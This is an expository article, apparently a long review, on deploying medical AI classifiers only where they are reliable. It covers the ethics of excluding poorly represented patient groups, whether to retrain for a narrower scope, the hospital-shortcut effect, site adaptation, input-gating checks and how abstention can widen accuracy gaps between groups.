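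Their decision procedure starts from that difference. The developer first asks whether the algorithm would do the poorly represented group more good than harm. If so, the developer should release it to everyone. Otherwise, the developer asks whether staff or software can reliably keep that group's cases away from the algorithm. If they can't, the developer should delay release for everyone. If they can, the developer may release it to the other groups, provided that those groups benefit substantially, nobody can get the missing data quickly, and the excluded group has proper care available. The case for this partial release weakens as these conditions fail, especially if the excluded group has a history of being mistreated.

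### Lower accuracy is not yet harm

A classifier can benefit even the group for which it is least accurate. *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World* (Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024) discusses a Singaporean system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. It catches 97.1% of cases that need a specialist among Malay patients, 99.3% among Indian patients and 100% among Chinese patients. Human graders may catch as few as 90%, so excluding Malay patients to protect them could cause more of them to go blind.

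That comparison uses the low end of the estimates for the human graders' sensitivity. Muyskens and colleagues also describe the system and the graders as roughly equal in sensitivity. If so, Malay patients would gain mainly from cheaper and faster screening. The gap between groups could still widen. Malays make up at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those referred to specialists. If the whole difference arose because fewer Malays attend screening, the system would lower their share of referrals to about 7.1%. Muyskens and colleagues accept a wider gap because all groups would be better off, and they recommend making it easier for Malay patients to attend screening.

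Whether exclusion helps or harms a group therefore depends on whether the classifier is worth more to that group than the fallback. The same comparison determines how an exclusion affects average utility. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2025) similarly proposes judging prediction models by their net benefit to each group.

The first premise also has exceptions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research on cases in which classifiers were more accurate for groups missing from the training data than for well-represented ones. The diagnosis may also be harder in one group than in another. More data would not close that gap, so a developer who promised to exclude a group only until more data arrived might never be able to include it. Developers should measure accuracy in a group before deciding to exclude it, though one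 validation image of type VI skin is not enough to do so.

### Historic injustice and unproven benefits

Past injustice is part of the reason the data are missing. Dark-skinned patients have less access to health care, trust it less, and take part in less research. In the Tuskegee study, American government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. On this view, selective deployment would add a second injustice, because the people whom researchers neglected or abused would wait longest for the benefits of research while people who were already better off moved further ahead.

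Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that anyone who finds such delays intolerable in general must also withhold the Cambridge algorithm from women. Limiting the objection to historically wronged groups doesn't avoid this conclusion, because men of African descent are more likely to get breast cancer than white men, and the algorithm leaves them out too. Vandersluis and Savulescu agree that worse-off groups deserve priority, but follow the philosopher Derek Parfit in holding that a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh it.

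They also distinguish an algorithm from emergency care. A hospital that turns away dark-skinned patients can stop immediately, but nobody can produce a melanoma classifier that is accurate for them just by deciding to. They concede that this distinction isn't sharp, since the data may be missing because nobody tried hard to reach those patients. Google was a $1.5 trillion company and could presumably have paid to collect more. They assume for the sake of argument that money could not quickly solve the problem. Without that assumption, the case for releasing DermAssist only to light-skinned people is much weaker.

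The argument also depends on the benefit to light-skinned patients being large, and Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that for DermAssist this is "postulated, but not proven". Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, make this lack of proof their main objection. A developer's own tests show a model at its best. Using the model in a clinic also changes what doctors do, so its accuracy in those tests may be weak evidence that patients end up healthier. If developers already expect it to fail for some groups, there is more reason to doubt the claims for the rest. The objection applies equally to giving an untested classifier to everyone. It supports Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues' proposal of a *silent evaluation*, in which the classifier runs in the background of ordinary care without affecting it.

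### When the fallback is poor

Whether excluded patients are worse off depends on what replaces the classifier for them. One example is DERM, software used in England to look for cancer in magnified photographs of the skin. NICE advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows the service to use DERM for three years while the company collects evidence. When DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the image. For people with black or brown skin, NICE wants a health professional to review the case as well.

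NICE restricted unsupervised use of DERM because it lacked evidence, not because it had found that DERM failed. The little evidence available suggested that DERM was accurate on darker skin, but an earlier NICE draft, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), reported that around 3% of the data came from people with black or brown skin.

The reviewers are scarce, however. NICE cites a 2021 report that found 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies in the English health service, and at least ten hospital trusts with no consultant dermatologist. If the review makes patients wait longer, it also harms the people it protects. The existing service may already fail them. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, one respondent wrote that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are on non-urgent pathways, where delays disproportionately affect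 older, Black and Asian patients. The figure is the respondent's, but NICE agreed that there was an unmet need.

The fallback could also get worse over time. *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare* (Feldblyum Le Blevennec, 2025) points out that small excluded groups, such as people with rare diseases, may depend on human experts indefinitely. If algorithms handle most patients, that expertise may decline. A dermatologist who no longer sees routine cases may become worse at recognising unusual ones. Software could instead free specialists to spend more time on excluded patients, but NICE found it unclear whether DERM would free any capacity. Feldblyum Le Blevennec argues that preserving human expertise is essential to using the algorithms ethically.

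### How exclusion stops data collection

Using a classifier can generate data for improving it, since clinics accumulate images, predictions and eventually diagnoses. An excluded group contributes nothing to these records unless someone arranges to collect its data separately. The next version is then trained on more data from the groups already in scope, but the evidence for admitting the excluded group is no better than before.

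Commercial incentives make this worse, because a company that can sell a version for the majority has less reason to spend money on everyone else. Advisers to the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, endorsed including patients of all skin types in studies. They would let a study go ahead without full coverage, but worried that companies might then lose the motivation to collect the harder-to-get data from darker-skinned people. Vandersluis and Savulescu recognise the problem and want regulators to check that a staged release has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan for the remaining groups. They want data collection to continue even where each extra case is expensive, with government money if necessary, but accept that some groups will always be too small.

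They also see an advantage in waiting for a later release, because excluded patients avoid the faults that emerge in the first one. These patients gain that advantage only if a later release includes them.

The most direct remedy is to run the classifier on the people left outside without using it to make decisions about them. The English arrangement does this. In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, Daly, the founder and chief executive of the company that makes DERM, says that a dermatologist reviews patients with darker skin after DERM has assessed them, so the company can still compare its software's answers with the dermatologist's. The comparison would be more informative if the dermatologist decided before seeing DERM's answer. Even then, a cancer that both missed would be discovered only later, if at all.

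### Groups, individuals and sites

Group labels are crude substitutes for individual risk. NICE refers to "black or brown skin", which Daly interprets as Fitzpatrick types V and VI. A patient who describes her skin as brown but whom a nurse grades as type IV might get a review under NICE's wording but not under Daly's. For the breast cancer algorithm, Vandersluis and Savulescu note that trans women and very young women may also be poorly represented, and a long list of exclusions would be hard to administer. They suggest that members of a group could sometimes use the classifier after seeing its accuracy for people like them, if somebody can estimate that accuracy from sparse data and it is high enough to be useful.

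*Generalization* (Goetz, Seedat and colleagues, 2024) explains why the groups that a model fails may not match familiar categories such as sex or ethnicity. A flexible model can fit its training data in many ways, and it often relies on superficial features that happen to accompany the diagnosis. This is more likely with medical data sets, which are often small and noisy, with many measurements per patient and many missing values. They may also reflect past prejudice or leave out parts of the population. Training first on a large general collection of photographs, a common remedy in other fields, is often unsuitable because medical data are so different.

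Goetz, Vandersluis and colleagues describe two ways to exclude individual cases instead of whole groups. Developers can set criteria for the data, drop training cases that don't meet them, and refer patients who don't meet them to a clinician once the model is in use. Or they can estimate how uncertain the model is about each patient and refer the doubtful cases. The first method can leave gaps in the training data that make existing biases worse. The second can fail the patients it is meant to protect, because the uncertainty estimate may generalise no better than the model. Abstention can also widen the gaps between groups. For medium- and high-risk uses, they want a human involved wherever the result directly affects a patient. They also warn against treating social categories as if they were biological. Sex differences in breast cancer are a reason to doubt that a model trained on women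 will work for men, but a difference in accuracy between ethnic groups may come from unequal care.

Excluding a site is usually easier to defend than excluding people by a protected attribute. If the Swiss programme stopped using its classifier on the Philips machine, it could later replace the machine, and a woman who wanted the classifier could perhaps go to another location. A patient excluded because of her skin colour cannot change it, and she would be excluded at every clinic that used the product. But if most of Hospital E's patients belong to one ethnic minority, excluding E has much the same effect as excluding patients by ethnicity, and the network should examine that decision just as carefully.

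Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, treating someone less favourably because of race, which includes colour, is direct discrimination, and good intentions are generally no defence. A rule that applies to everyone but puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Excluding a hospital would normally raise only the question of indirect discrimination, while excluding patients by skin colour raises the question of direct discrimination. The answer in the second case may depend largely on whether the fallback counts as less favourable treatment. An extra review by a dermatologist seems unlikely to count, but a six-month wait for one might.

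Vandersluis and Savulescu fear that the law in many countries favours giving everyone the same algorithm, even when that delays access for all or harms the people for whom it works poorly. Regulators have not settled when, if ever, companies may market a tool that is biased against some groups, and *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, published in 2026, still calls for guidance on this.

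### The conditions and how to check them

Defenders of selective deployment attach conditions to it, including disclosure, so that excluded patients know that they are excluded, why, and when this is likely to change. An inspector can check whether a clinic publishes this information and whether the accuracy it states for each group matches the test results. Finding out whether patients understand the information would take a survey.

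A second condition is that excluded patients have a funded fallback. Vandersluis and Savulescu want easier, subsidised access to clinicians who are better trained to diagnose diverse patients. Budgets, staffing and waiting times are easy to audit. In England the cost is small. DERM costs £30 per referral, and a virtual review adds £8.20 if health service staff do it or £17 if the company's own dermatologist does. Goetz and colleagues set a higher standard by asking that excluded patients get equivalent care. Verifying that requires comparing missed cancers between groups, which takes years and yields few cases in a small group.

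The promise to collect data is easy to check if it includes numbers, such as how many confirmed melanomas in dark-skinned patients the company will add each year. NICE requires the company to confirm annually that it is gathering the evidence as planned. The company also gives a small discount to services that share their biopsy results. In the United States, according to The Hospitalist, the FDA allowed the sale of DermaSensor, another device for assessing skin lesions, on condition that its maker did further tests in groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies. An outsider would find it much harder to judge whether a company lacks data because the disease is rare or because the company made little effort. Vandersluis and Savulescu's argument depends heavily on the answer, so a regulator would need to see what the company spent and whom it tried to recruit.

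A review date is the simplest condition to verify, but it has little effect unless something happens when the date passes. NICE will review the evidence after three years, and it may revise or withdraw its guidance earlier if the company doesn't keep to the plan. In March 2026 NICE updated the evidence plan and left the recommendations unchanged. The threat of withdrawal would give the company a strong reason to collect the data, but withdrawal would also take the software away from patients for whom it works well, which is the levelling down that Vandersluis and Savulescu set out to avoid. A contract that cut the company's fees until it delivered the data would put the cost on the company instead.

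## Deciding whether to retrain for the narrower scope

A hospital network that has excluded Hospital E still has a model built for all five hospitals. It can keep using that model at the other four, train a new model on data from those four, or adapt the existing model to each of them, for example by changing the cut-off or retraining the last layer of a neural network on local cases.

| Choice | Data for training | Labels | Upkeep |
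|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the general model | None | Enough to test it at each site | One model |
| Retrain on in-scope data only | The original training data, sorted by site | The existing ones, plus fresh ones for testing | One model, and a new one whenever the scope changes |
| Adapt the general model to each site | Local cases, and usually access to the model's internals | From a dozen to several thousand per site, plus fresh ones for testing | One version per site |

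A hospital that buys its classifier may be able to change only the cut-off, because the vendor holds the training data and the model's internals.

Narrowing the scope never lowers the best worst-case accuracy that a model could achieve, but developers have to find a good model with limited data. Leaving E's cases out of training helps if fitting them makes the model less accurate at the other hospitals, as fitting site B's cases did in the two-feature example. It hurts if they contain information that the other hospitals' cases lack. If E supplied only 3% of the training data, ordinary training without it will probably produce nearly the same model. The change could be larger if the developers had used a group-robust method, because E would then have had much more influence on the original model.

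### The hospital shortcut

The best-known evidence that adding training data from another hospital can do harm comes from *When More is Less* (2023). Compton, Zhang and colleagues used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, and nine yes-or-no labels such as pneumonia. For each label, they paired each of the four hospitals with each of the other three, which gave 108 comparisons. In each comparison, they trained one network on the first hospital's images and another on both hospitals' images, then tested both networks at both hospitals. They split the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded each network's accuracy in its worst group.

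Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. This is surprising because the second network had trained on images from both test hospitals, and the first on images from only one. Some of the benefit in the other comparisons came from having more images. When the researchers cut the combined data to the size of the first hospital's, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

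They attribute the declines to a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in the MIMIC collection and 1.3% of those in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the combined data, knowing where an image came from therefore helps to predict the diagnosis, and a network can reduce its training error by recognising the hospital. It then becomes more likely to predict pneumonia for MIMIC images and less likely to predict it for NIH images. The extra errors are false alarms for healthy patients in MIMIC and missed diagnoses for sick patients in NIH.

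Networks can easily identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an X-ray, a network picked the right collection out of four 73% of the time. Networks trained only to find disease also developed internal features that separated the hospitals almost perfectly, even hospitals absent from their training data. The same features separated sick from healthy patients only 70–80% of the time.

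In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose in the groups that the shortcut gets right and fell in those it gets wrong. Better recognition of disease wouldn't produce that pattern. Compton and colleagues also point out that in 44 of the 47 declines, the worst group was one the shortcut gets wrong. This is weaker evidence, since the same was true in 48 of the 61 other comparisons.

Median worst-group accuracy across these networks was only 0.36 for an enlarged heart and 0.16 for pneumonia. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the cut-off, so separate cut-offs for each hospital might have removed some of the declines.

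One remedy is to balance the data by dropping healthy patients' images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match. Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding a second hospital's images had done harm, but only 33 of those 45 balanced networks beat the network trained on one hospital. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding a second hospital's images had helped, probably because it discards images.

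Every test in the study covered both hospitals, so the results apply to choosing training data for a classifier that will be used at both. They don't show whether to include training data from a hospital outside the scope. The shortcut may matter less in a narrower deployment. If all the images come from one hospital, the hospital signal is much the same in each and would mostly move the scores up or down together, which a new cut-off could correct. The shortcut can still be a problem in a network with four hospitals in scope, because their disease rates may differ even after E is excluded.

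*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) comes closer to the narrower question. It considers adding data from 11 other hospitals to train a model that predicts deaths in intensive care and would be used at only one American hospital. It finds that extra sources can lower overall accuracy and performance for the worst-off subgroup. If a hospital with 1,000 cases adds 9,000 from elsewhere, nine tenths of its training data describe other populations, and the larger sample may not make up for that. The paper suggests measuring how much each candidate's data differ from the hospital's own and adding the most similar first. By this measure, a hospital outside the scope might still be a useful source of training data.

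### A hospital's own data or everyone's

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared local training, which uses only the target hospital's own data, with *domain generalisation*, which uses data from several sites to try to produce a model that works at an unseen site. They tested seven specialised methods, including group DRO and invariant risk minimisation, along with ordinary training on the combined data. They concluded that local training did better "in almost all cases". For pneumonia at a hospital outside the United States, local training gave a c-statistic of 0.841, compared with 0.718 for ordinary training on other hospitals' data and 0.756 for the best specialised method.

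That is a large advantage, but the local model trained on most of a collection of 100,000 images, and few hospitals could label that many. Many of the other comparisons also favoured local training by design. The researchers had planted misleading features whose meaning changed at the target site, so only a model with data from that site could learn to use them correctly. Local training did worse in the one unaltered test on intensive-care records. A model for the southern United States scored 0.852 when trained on southern patients and 0.879 when trained on patients from three other regions, perhaps because patients in the South differed little from the rest.

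A network that already has data from its hospitals has a better option than leaving the target out, which is to train on everything. Zhang and colleagues report that comparison too:

| Task | Target site's data only | All sites, including the target |
|---|---|---|
| Eight chest X-ray labels together | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| Pneumonia only | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.852 | 0.878 |

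Training on all sites was slightly better twice and worse once. The pneumonia results varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs, so a difference of 0.029 is weak evidence that either approach is better.

More recent work also finds small differences when every site has plenty of data. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) used records of 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems to predict 12 outcomes. Their best model had an average c-statistic of 0.810 when they trained and used it at the same system, and 0.785 when they moved it to another. Training on all three systems raised the average only to 0.816. With LightGBM, a standard method for tabular data, combined training was slightly worse than local training at two of the three systems.

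*Federated learning* trains a shared model without moving patients' records between hospitals. Burkhart and colleagues found that shared models had no consistent advantage over local ones when a system trained on all its own data. Shared models helped most where local data were scarce, and local models generally matched them with about 3,000 training examples, though the number varied by system and measure. In the five-hospital network, small hospitals like D are therefore the most likely to need the others' data.

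The case for broad training is stronger when a disease is rare. The smallest collection that Compton and colleagues used has about 310 images of a collapsed lung, and the largest has about 10,000. A network trained only on the smaller collection may have too few examples to learn what the condition looks like, so adding more could be worth the risk that it learns a shortcut. Adding a second hospital's images also almost always improved detection of enlarged hearts in the worst group, though enlarged hearts are easier to recognise than pneumonia.

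Group-robust training and site labels don't reliably improve on simple pooling. The *ARMD-Predict* models, which predict antibiotic resistance, had a median c-statistic of 0.720 at one hospital system with pooled training and 0.711 with group DRO. Adding each case's hospital as an input to the pooled model changed the median by less than 0.001, though the same step would have solved the two-feature example. In these data, the features probably predicted resistance in much the same way at all four hospital systems.

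### General models and medical specialists

Developers can also start from a model that someone else has trained on a large general collection. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 12 medical datasets to compare 18 models that handle both images and text. The specialist models were trained mainly on medical material, and the generalist models on images and text from the web and elsewhere.

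Without adaptation, the specialists outperformed the generalists by an average of 0.04 in c-statistic on diagnosis, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and by 0.07 in accuracy on questions about images. The researchers then adapted the generalists with labelled examples from each task. For diagnosis, they left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the image features it produced. The adapted generalists outperformed the unadapted specialists by 0.18 on diagnosis and 0.09 on questions. On one chest X-ray dataset, adaptation raised the generalists' average c-statistic from 0.504, about the level of guessing, to 0.845.

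These comparisons gave task-specific labels to either the specialists or the generalists, but not both. When Zhong and colleagues adapted both, using kinds of image unfamiliar to the specialists, the generalists' lead shrank to 0.05 on diagnosis (95% interval −0.01 to 0.11) and 0.06 on answering questions. This still suggests that broad training is at least as good a starting point as specialist training for unusual images.

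The specialist models in this study are trained for medicine as a whole, however, and a model for four particular hospitals is much narrower. The researchers did not test changes of scanner or hospital, or work out how many labels adaptation needs. The diagnosis datasets had between 364 and 223,414 training images, so the "light" adaptation took little computing but sometimes used many labels.

### Adapting a model to one site

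The cheapest adaptation leaves the model alone and corrects its probabilities for the local frequency of the condition. *ARMD-Predict* offers this to hospitals that did not contribute training data. If π is the share of resistant infections and p is the predicted probability of resistance, then

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{local}}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{model}}) - \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{train}}) + \operatorname{logit}(\pi_{\text{local}}),$$

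where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If 20% of infections in the training data were resistant and 40% are resistant locally, a prediction of 30% becomes 53%. The developers tested this on hospitals left out of training. In the five cases where the local rate differed by at least three percentage points, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 0.061 to 0.037. The test used each hospital's true rate during the study period, which a real user would have to estimate from older records.

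The correction is right only under label shift. It leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't help a hospital where the model ranks them badly.

A hospital with some labelled cases can also use them to weight models from several sites. Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026), in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, combine models trained on pooled data with models trained at single sites, and choose the weights that predict best for a small local sample. They used data from up to 100 patients at the target centre to predict when people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. At nine of ten American centres, the method matched or beat a combination of models trained only on pooled data.

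In simulations with moderate differences between sites and 25 local patients, Bayly and colleagues' weighting method had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.028 for models that used only those patients. With 150 local patients, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008. The method had no advantage without local data, and it did worse than the pooled combination when sites differed strongly. It predicts the time to an event instead of a category, but a classifier could use the same weighting.

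Retraining part of the model is more powerful but riskier. In *MedAdaptAgent*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built software that uses a language model to plan and run adaptation experiments on a medical-imaging model. They adapted classifiers to new data in 13 cases, mostly from other hospitals or collections, using 12 labelled images in all but one case.

| Method | Average c-statistic | Made worse | Largest loss |
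|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.810 | – | – |
| Retrain every layer | 0.712 | 10 of 13 | 0.510 |
| Retrain the last layer | 0.846 | 6 of 13 | 0.067 |
| *MedAdaptAgent* | 0.837 | 3 of 13 | 0.107 |

Retraining only the last layer gave the best average, but it made nearly half of the classifiers worse. A hospital with 12 labels would struggle to tell whether its classifier was one of them. In one case, an adapted model did better than the original on the labelled images but scored 0.617 on the remaining images, where the original scored 0.788. When Gu and colleagues repeated the work with four different draws of labelled images, the software's choice of adaptation changed on 12 of the 13 tasks.

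Across 52 decisions, choosing the model with the highest score on the labelled images led to 13 harmful updates. Requiring evidence that an update beats the original model reduced this to 9.

Adaptation helped models that outline organs or tumours much more. With 20 labelled images, average overlap with the experts' outlines rose from 0.483 to 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the ten models got worse. Several had started near zero, for instance because they were trained on CT scans but applied to MRI scans, so they had plenty of room to improve. Images from the same patient could appear in both the adaptation and test sets, which may have raised the scores.

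### A test that a team can run

A hospital network has to run its own comparison to decide whether to retrain, because these studies can't settle the question for a particular network. It can train one version on all the available data and another on only the in-scope data, with the same design and tuning effort. If it has the labels, it can add a version adapted to each site. It then tests every version on the same fresh cases from each in-scope hospital and compares the versions by their accuracy at the hospital where each does worst. If it tries many versions, it needs a second fresh sample to estimate the chosen version's accuracy, because the best score on the first sample is likely to be inflated by chance (the winner's curse).

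Testing both models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise, because only cases where one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Suppose the general model is right for 324 of 400 new patients at Hospital D and the retrained model is right for 340. If the retrained model corrects 28 of the general model's errors and makes 12 new ones, the gain is 4 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.9 to 7.1. With a separate sample of 400 patients for each model, the interval would be −1.2 to 9.2, so the network could not be confident of any gain.

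The network should check accuracy at every hospital as well as the minimum. If retraining raises accuracy at D from 0.81 to 0.85 but lowers it at C from 0.90 to 0.83, the worst case improves by two points. But C has nearly three times as many patients as D, so the network makes about 110 fewer correct decisions per 10,000. The network should also run both versions on old cases from E, in case some future ones get past the gate.

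If the retrained model shows no clear gain, the network can keep the general one, which needs no new approval and already has a track record at these hospitals. Separate models for each hospital need a larger gain to justify them, because staff must train, release and keep track of four models instead of one, and send each patient's images to the right one. Testing them takes about as many labels as testing a shared model properly, since a shared model also needs a test at every hospital.

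The network can compare the cost of maintaining a separate model for D with the gain in accuracy. If D sees 7,000 patients a year, a 4-point improvement there means 280 more correct decisions. If the model costs £60,000 a year to maintain, each additional correct decision costs about £214. Spending the same money on second readings of D's borderline cases might produce more correct decisions.

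## Keeping out-of-scope cases away from the classifier

The gate has to keep Hospital E's cases away from whichever model the hospital network chooses. That is harder if the network pools images at a shared reading centre, if staff sometimes enter the wrong hospital code, or if a hospital in scope buys a new machine.

### The checks in order

A gate can run in four steps:

1. Compare the recorded attributes, such as the site, machine and patient's age, with the values that the scope statement allows.
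2. Check the quality of the input, for example whether a view is missing or the image is too dark.
3. Score how closely the input resembles the reference data.
4. Send the case to the classifier if it has passed every check and to the fallback if it hasn't, and record the reason.

Dario and colleagues built a gate like this for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits of the permitted approach. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images supplied for training met those limits, so the researchers removed the rest. The gate then measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and number of edges, and rejects images with values that were very rare in training. After the network has processed the image, a last check compares the network's internal values with those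 from correct detections in training.

Checking recorded attributes fails when the record is wrong or omits something important. Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to test pictures but left the position data unchanged, so the first check could not detect the alterations. In a hospital, a technician might update a machine's image processing without updating the version number in the files. Blank fields are noticed quickly because they send more cases to the fallback, but wrong values can't be detected from the gate's log. The network could look for wrong values by training a small model to predict the machine from the image and investigating cases where the prediction differs from the record. This is probably feasible, since neural networks can easily identify the hospital an X-ray came from.

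Quality checks miss images that are technically fine but show something unfamiliar, such as a breast implant. They also reject good images. If each of four quality limits excludes a different 1% of ordinary images, the gate sends 4% of them to the fallback for no benefit. A sudden rise in rejections at one hospital could come from a faulty machine or a harmless change of settings, and staff have to look at some of the rejected images to find out which.

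Similarity scores usually measure distance using features the classifier has learned, which may not include the relevant ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with a c-statistic of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs. In networks trained on a thousand kinds of image, keeping only the features that best identified one foreign collection improved detection of that collection but could worsen detection of others. Developers therefore can't choose the right features without knowing what kind of foreign input will arrive. When a similarity score fails in this way, the foreign cases look normal, and the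 failure appears only later as wrong diagnoses.

Routing can fail even if every check is accurate when it runs. If the software sends cases to the classifier whenever a check crashes, a fault in the gate lets everything through. Rejected cases can also wait in a queue that nobody reads. The network can find both problems by comparing the gate's log with the final reports. Every rejected case should have a result from the fallback and none from the classifier.

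### Unusual inputs and likely errors

A similarity score identifies unusual inputs, but a hospital mainly wants to avoid wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a run-time check should aim to detect likely errors, and that detecting unusual inputs is only a substitute. They call this aim *out-of-model-scope detection*. The "model scope" is the set of individual inputs that a classifier gets right, rather than a set of data distributions.

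A detector of unusual inputs can reject images that the classifier gets right and accept images that it gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues tested a ten-category image classifier on progressively brighter photographs. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the unaltered photographs to 80.4% at the first step and 37.9% at the last. Even at the last step, it recognised a washed-out picture of a cat, which a good detector would have rejected as unusual. It also misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog, which the detector would have accepted.

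The researchers then asked how many errors a perfect detector of unusual inputs would catch. They could simulate one because they knew which test images came from outside the training distribution. Across 27 test collections and two types of network, it usually missed more than 7% of the errors, even when the outside images belonged to categories absent from the network's training data. It missed more when the outside images were altered versions of familiar ones. The ranking of six real detectors also depended on whether the researchers scored them on finding unusual inputs or on finding errors.

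This suggests testing a gate on errors wherever labels exist. Dario and colleagues measure the share of pictures with wrong outputs that each check catches, the share it misses, and the share of correct outputs it rejects. Guérin and colleagues also found an easy way to improve one detector. Their network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and leaving out such images when fitting the detector raised the share of errors it caught from 0.75 to 0.77.

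Other researchers look for signs of error inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the internal features the model normally relies on are absent. An image can look valid and produce a confident output without activating those features.

Guérin and colleagues are right about the aim for a single prediction, but a gate that enforces a scope has to do more. The classifier is right for 68% of Hospital E's patients, and a perfect error detector would let those cases through. But nobody has a perfect error detector, and the network excluded Hospital E because of the classifier's record there. The gate should reject all of E's cases until someone shows that a detector works on them.

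### Competence regions at new sites

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, tested how much such scores can help at a site that the developers have never seen. They used nine classifiers, nine scores and 32 tasks. In each task, they trained a classifier on several sources of images and tested it on a source they had left out. They set each score's threshold to accept 95% of images from the training distribution, and called the accepted inputs the *competence region*. Meyer and Pebesma's area of applicability for maps uses a similar idea.

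The table gives median results for two of the scores. One is an image's distance to the nearest training images in the classifier's feature space, and the other is the classifier's confidence in its chosen category. The gain is accuracy on accepted images minus accuracy on all images from the new source, in percentage points.

| Collection | Gain, distance | Coverage, distance | Gain, confidence | Coverage, confidence |
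|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 11 | 66% | 7 | 84% |
| OfficeHome | 8 | 82% | 8 | 84% |
| VLCS | 2 | 87% | 2 | 93% |
| TerraIncognita | 32 | 37% | 4 | 85% |
| DomainNet | 4 | 85% | 3 | 94% |
| SVIRO | 4 | 28% | 4 | 60% |

Accuracy rose in the accepted region for every collection, but the share of images rejected varied widely. On TerraIncognita, which consists of animal photographs from automatic cameras, the distance score improved accuracy substantially by rejecting 63% of the images. Even then, accuracy on the accepted images was typically 8 points lower than on images from the training sources. On SVIRO, the score rejected 72% of the images and accuracy rose by 4 points. Knowing that a threshold rejects 5% of familiar cases therefore does little to predict how many cases a new hospital will have to send to its fallback.

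Müller and colleagues also tried a threshold meant to guarantee the original accuracy at the new source. With one of the better scores this usually worked, but coverage was low and it failed on some sources. Classifiers trained for robustness, including one trained with group DRO, were no more accurate in the accepted region than an ordinarily trained one. Current networks and scores may do better than those of 2023, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that robust training will make a gate unnecessary.

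### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

Confidence is the most convenient score because nearly every classifier produces one. A hospital network could keep Hospital E in scope and have the classifier abstain whenever it is unsure, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) shows why this can fail.

They define the *margin* m of a prediction as the classifier's confidence, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A classifier that abstains when its confidence is below τ discards every case with a margin between −τ and τ. Its accuracy on the cases it keeps is

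$$A(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(m \ge \tau)}{\Pr(m \ge \tau) + \Pr(m \le -\tau)}.$$

Abstaining raises accuracy if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions that includes the normal distribution, raising the confidence threshold raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy was at least 50% before any abstention. Below 50%, raising the threshold lowers accuracy because most of the confident predictions are wrong.

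Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate on a group that makes up 90% of patients, and 40% accurate on the rest. Let the margins in each group be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and set the abstention threshold τ to 1. Accuracy rises to 98% in the large group but falls to 32% in the small one. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 94%, so a developer who looked only at the average would think abstention had worked well.

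Jones and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in five collections of images and text. In each one, a misleading feature usually went with the correct label, and the classifier did worst on the group for which it didn't. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

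One medical example concerns fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the fluid. It may then confidently label a patient with fluid and no drain as healthy, though this is the patient who most needs a diagnosis. When the network abstained more often, accuracy for these patients sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

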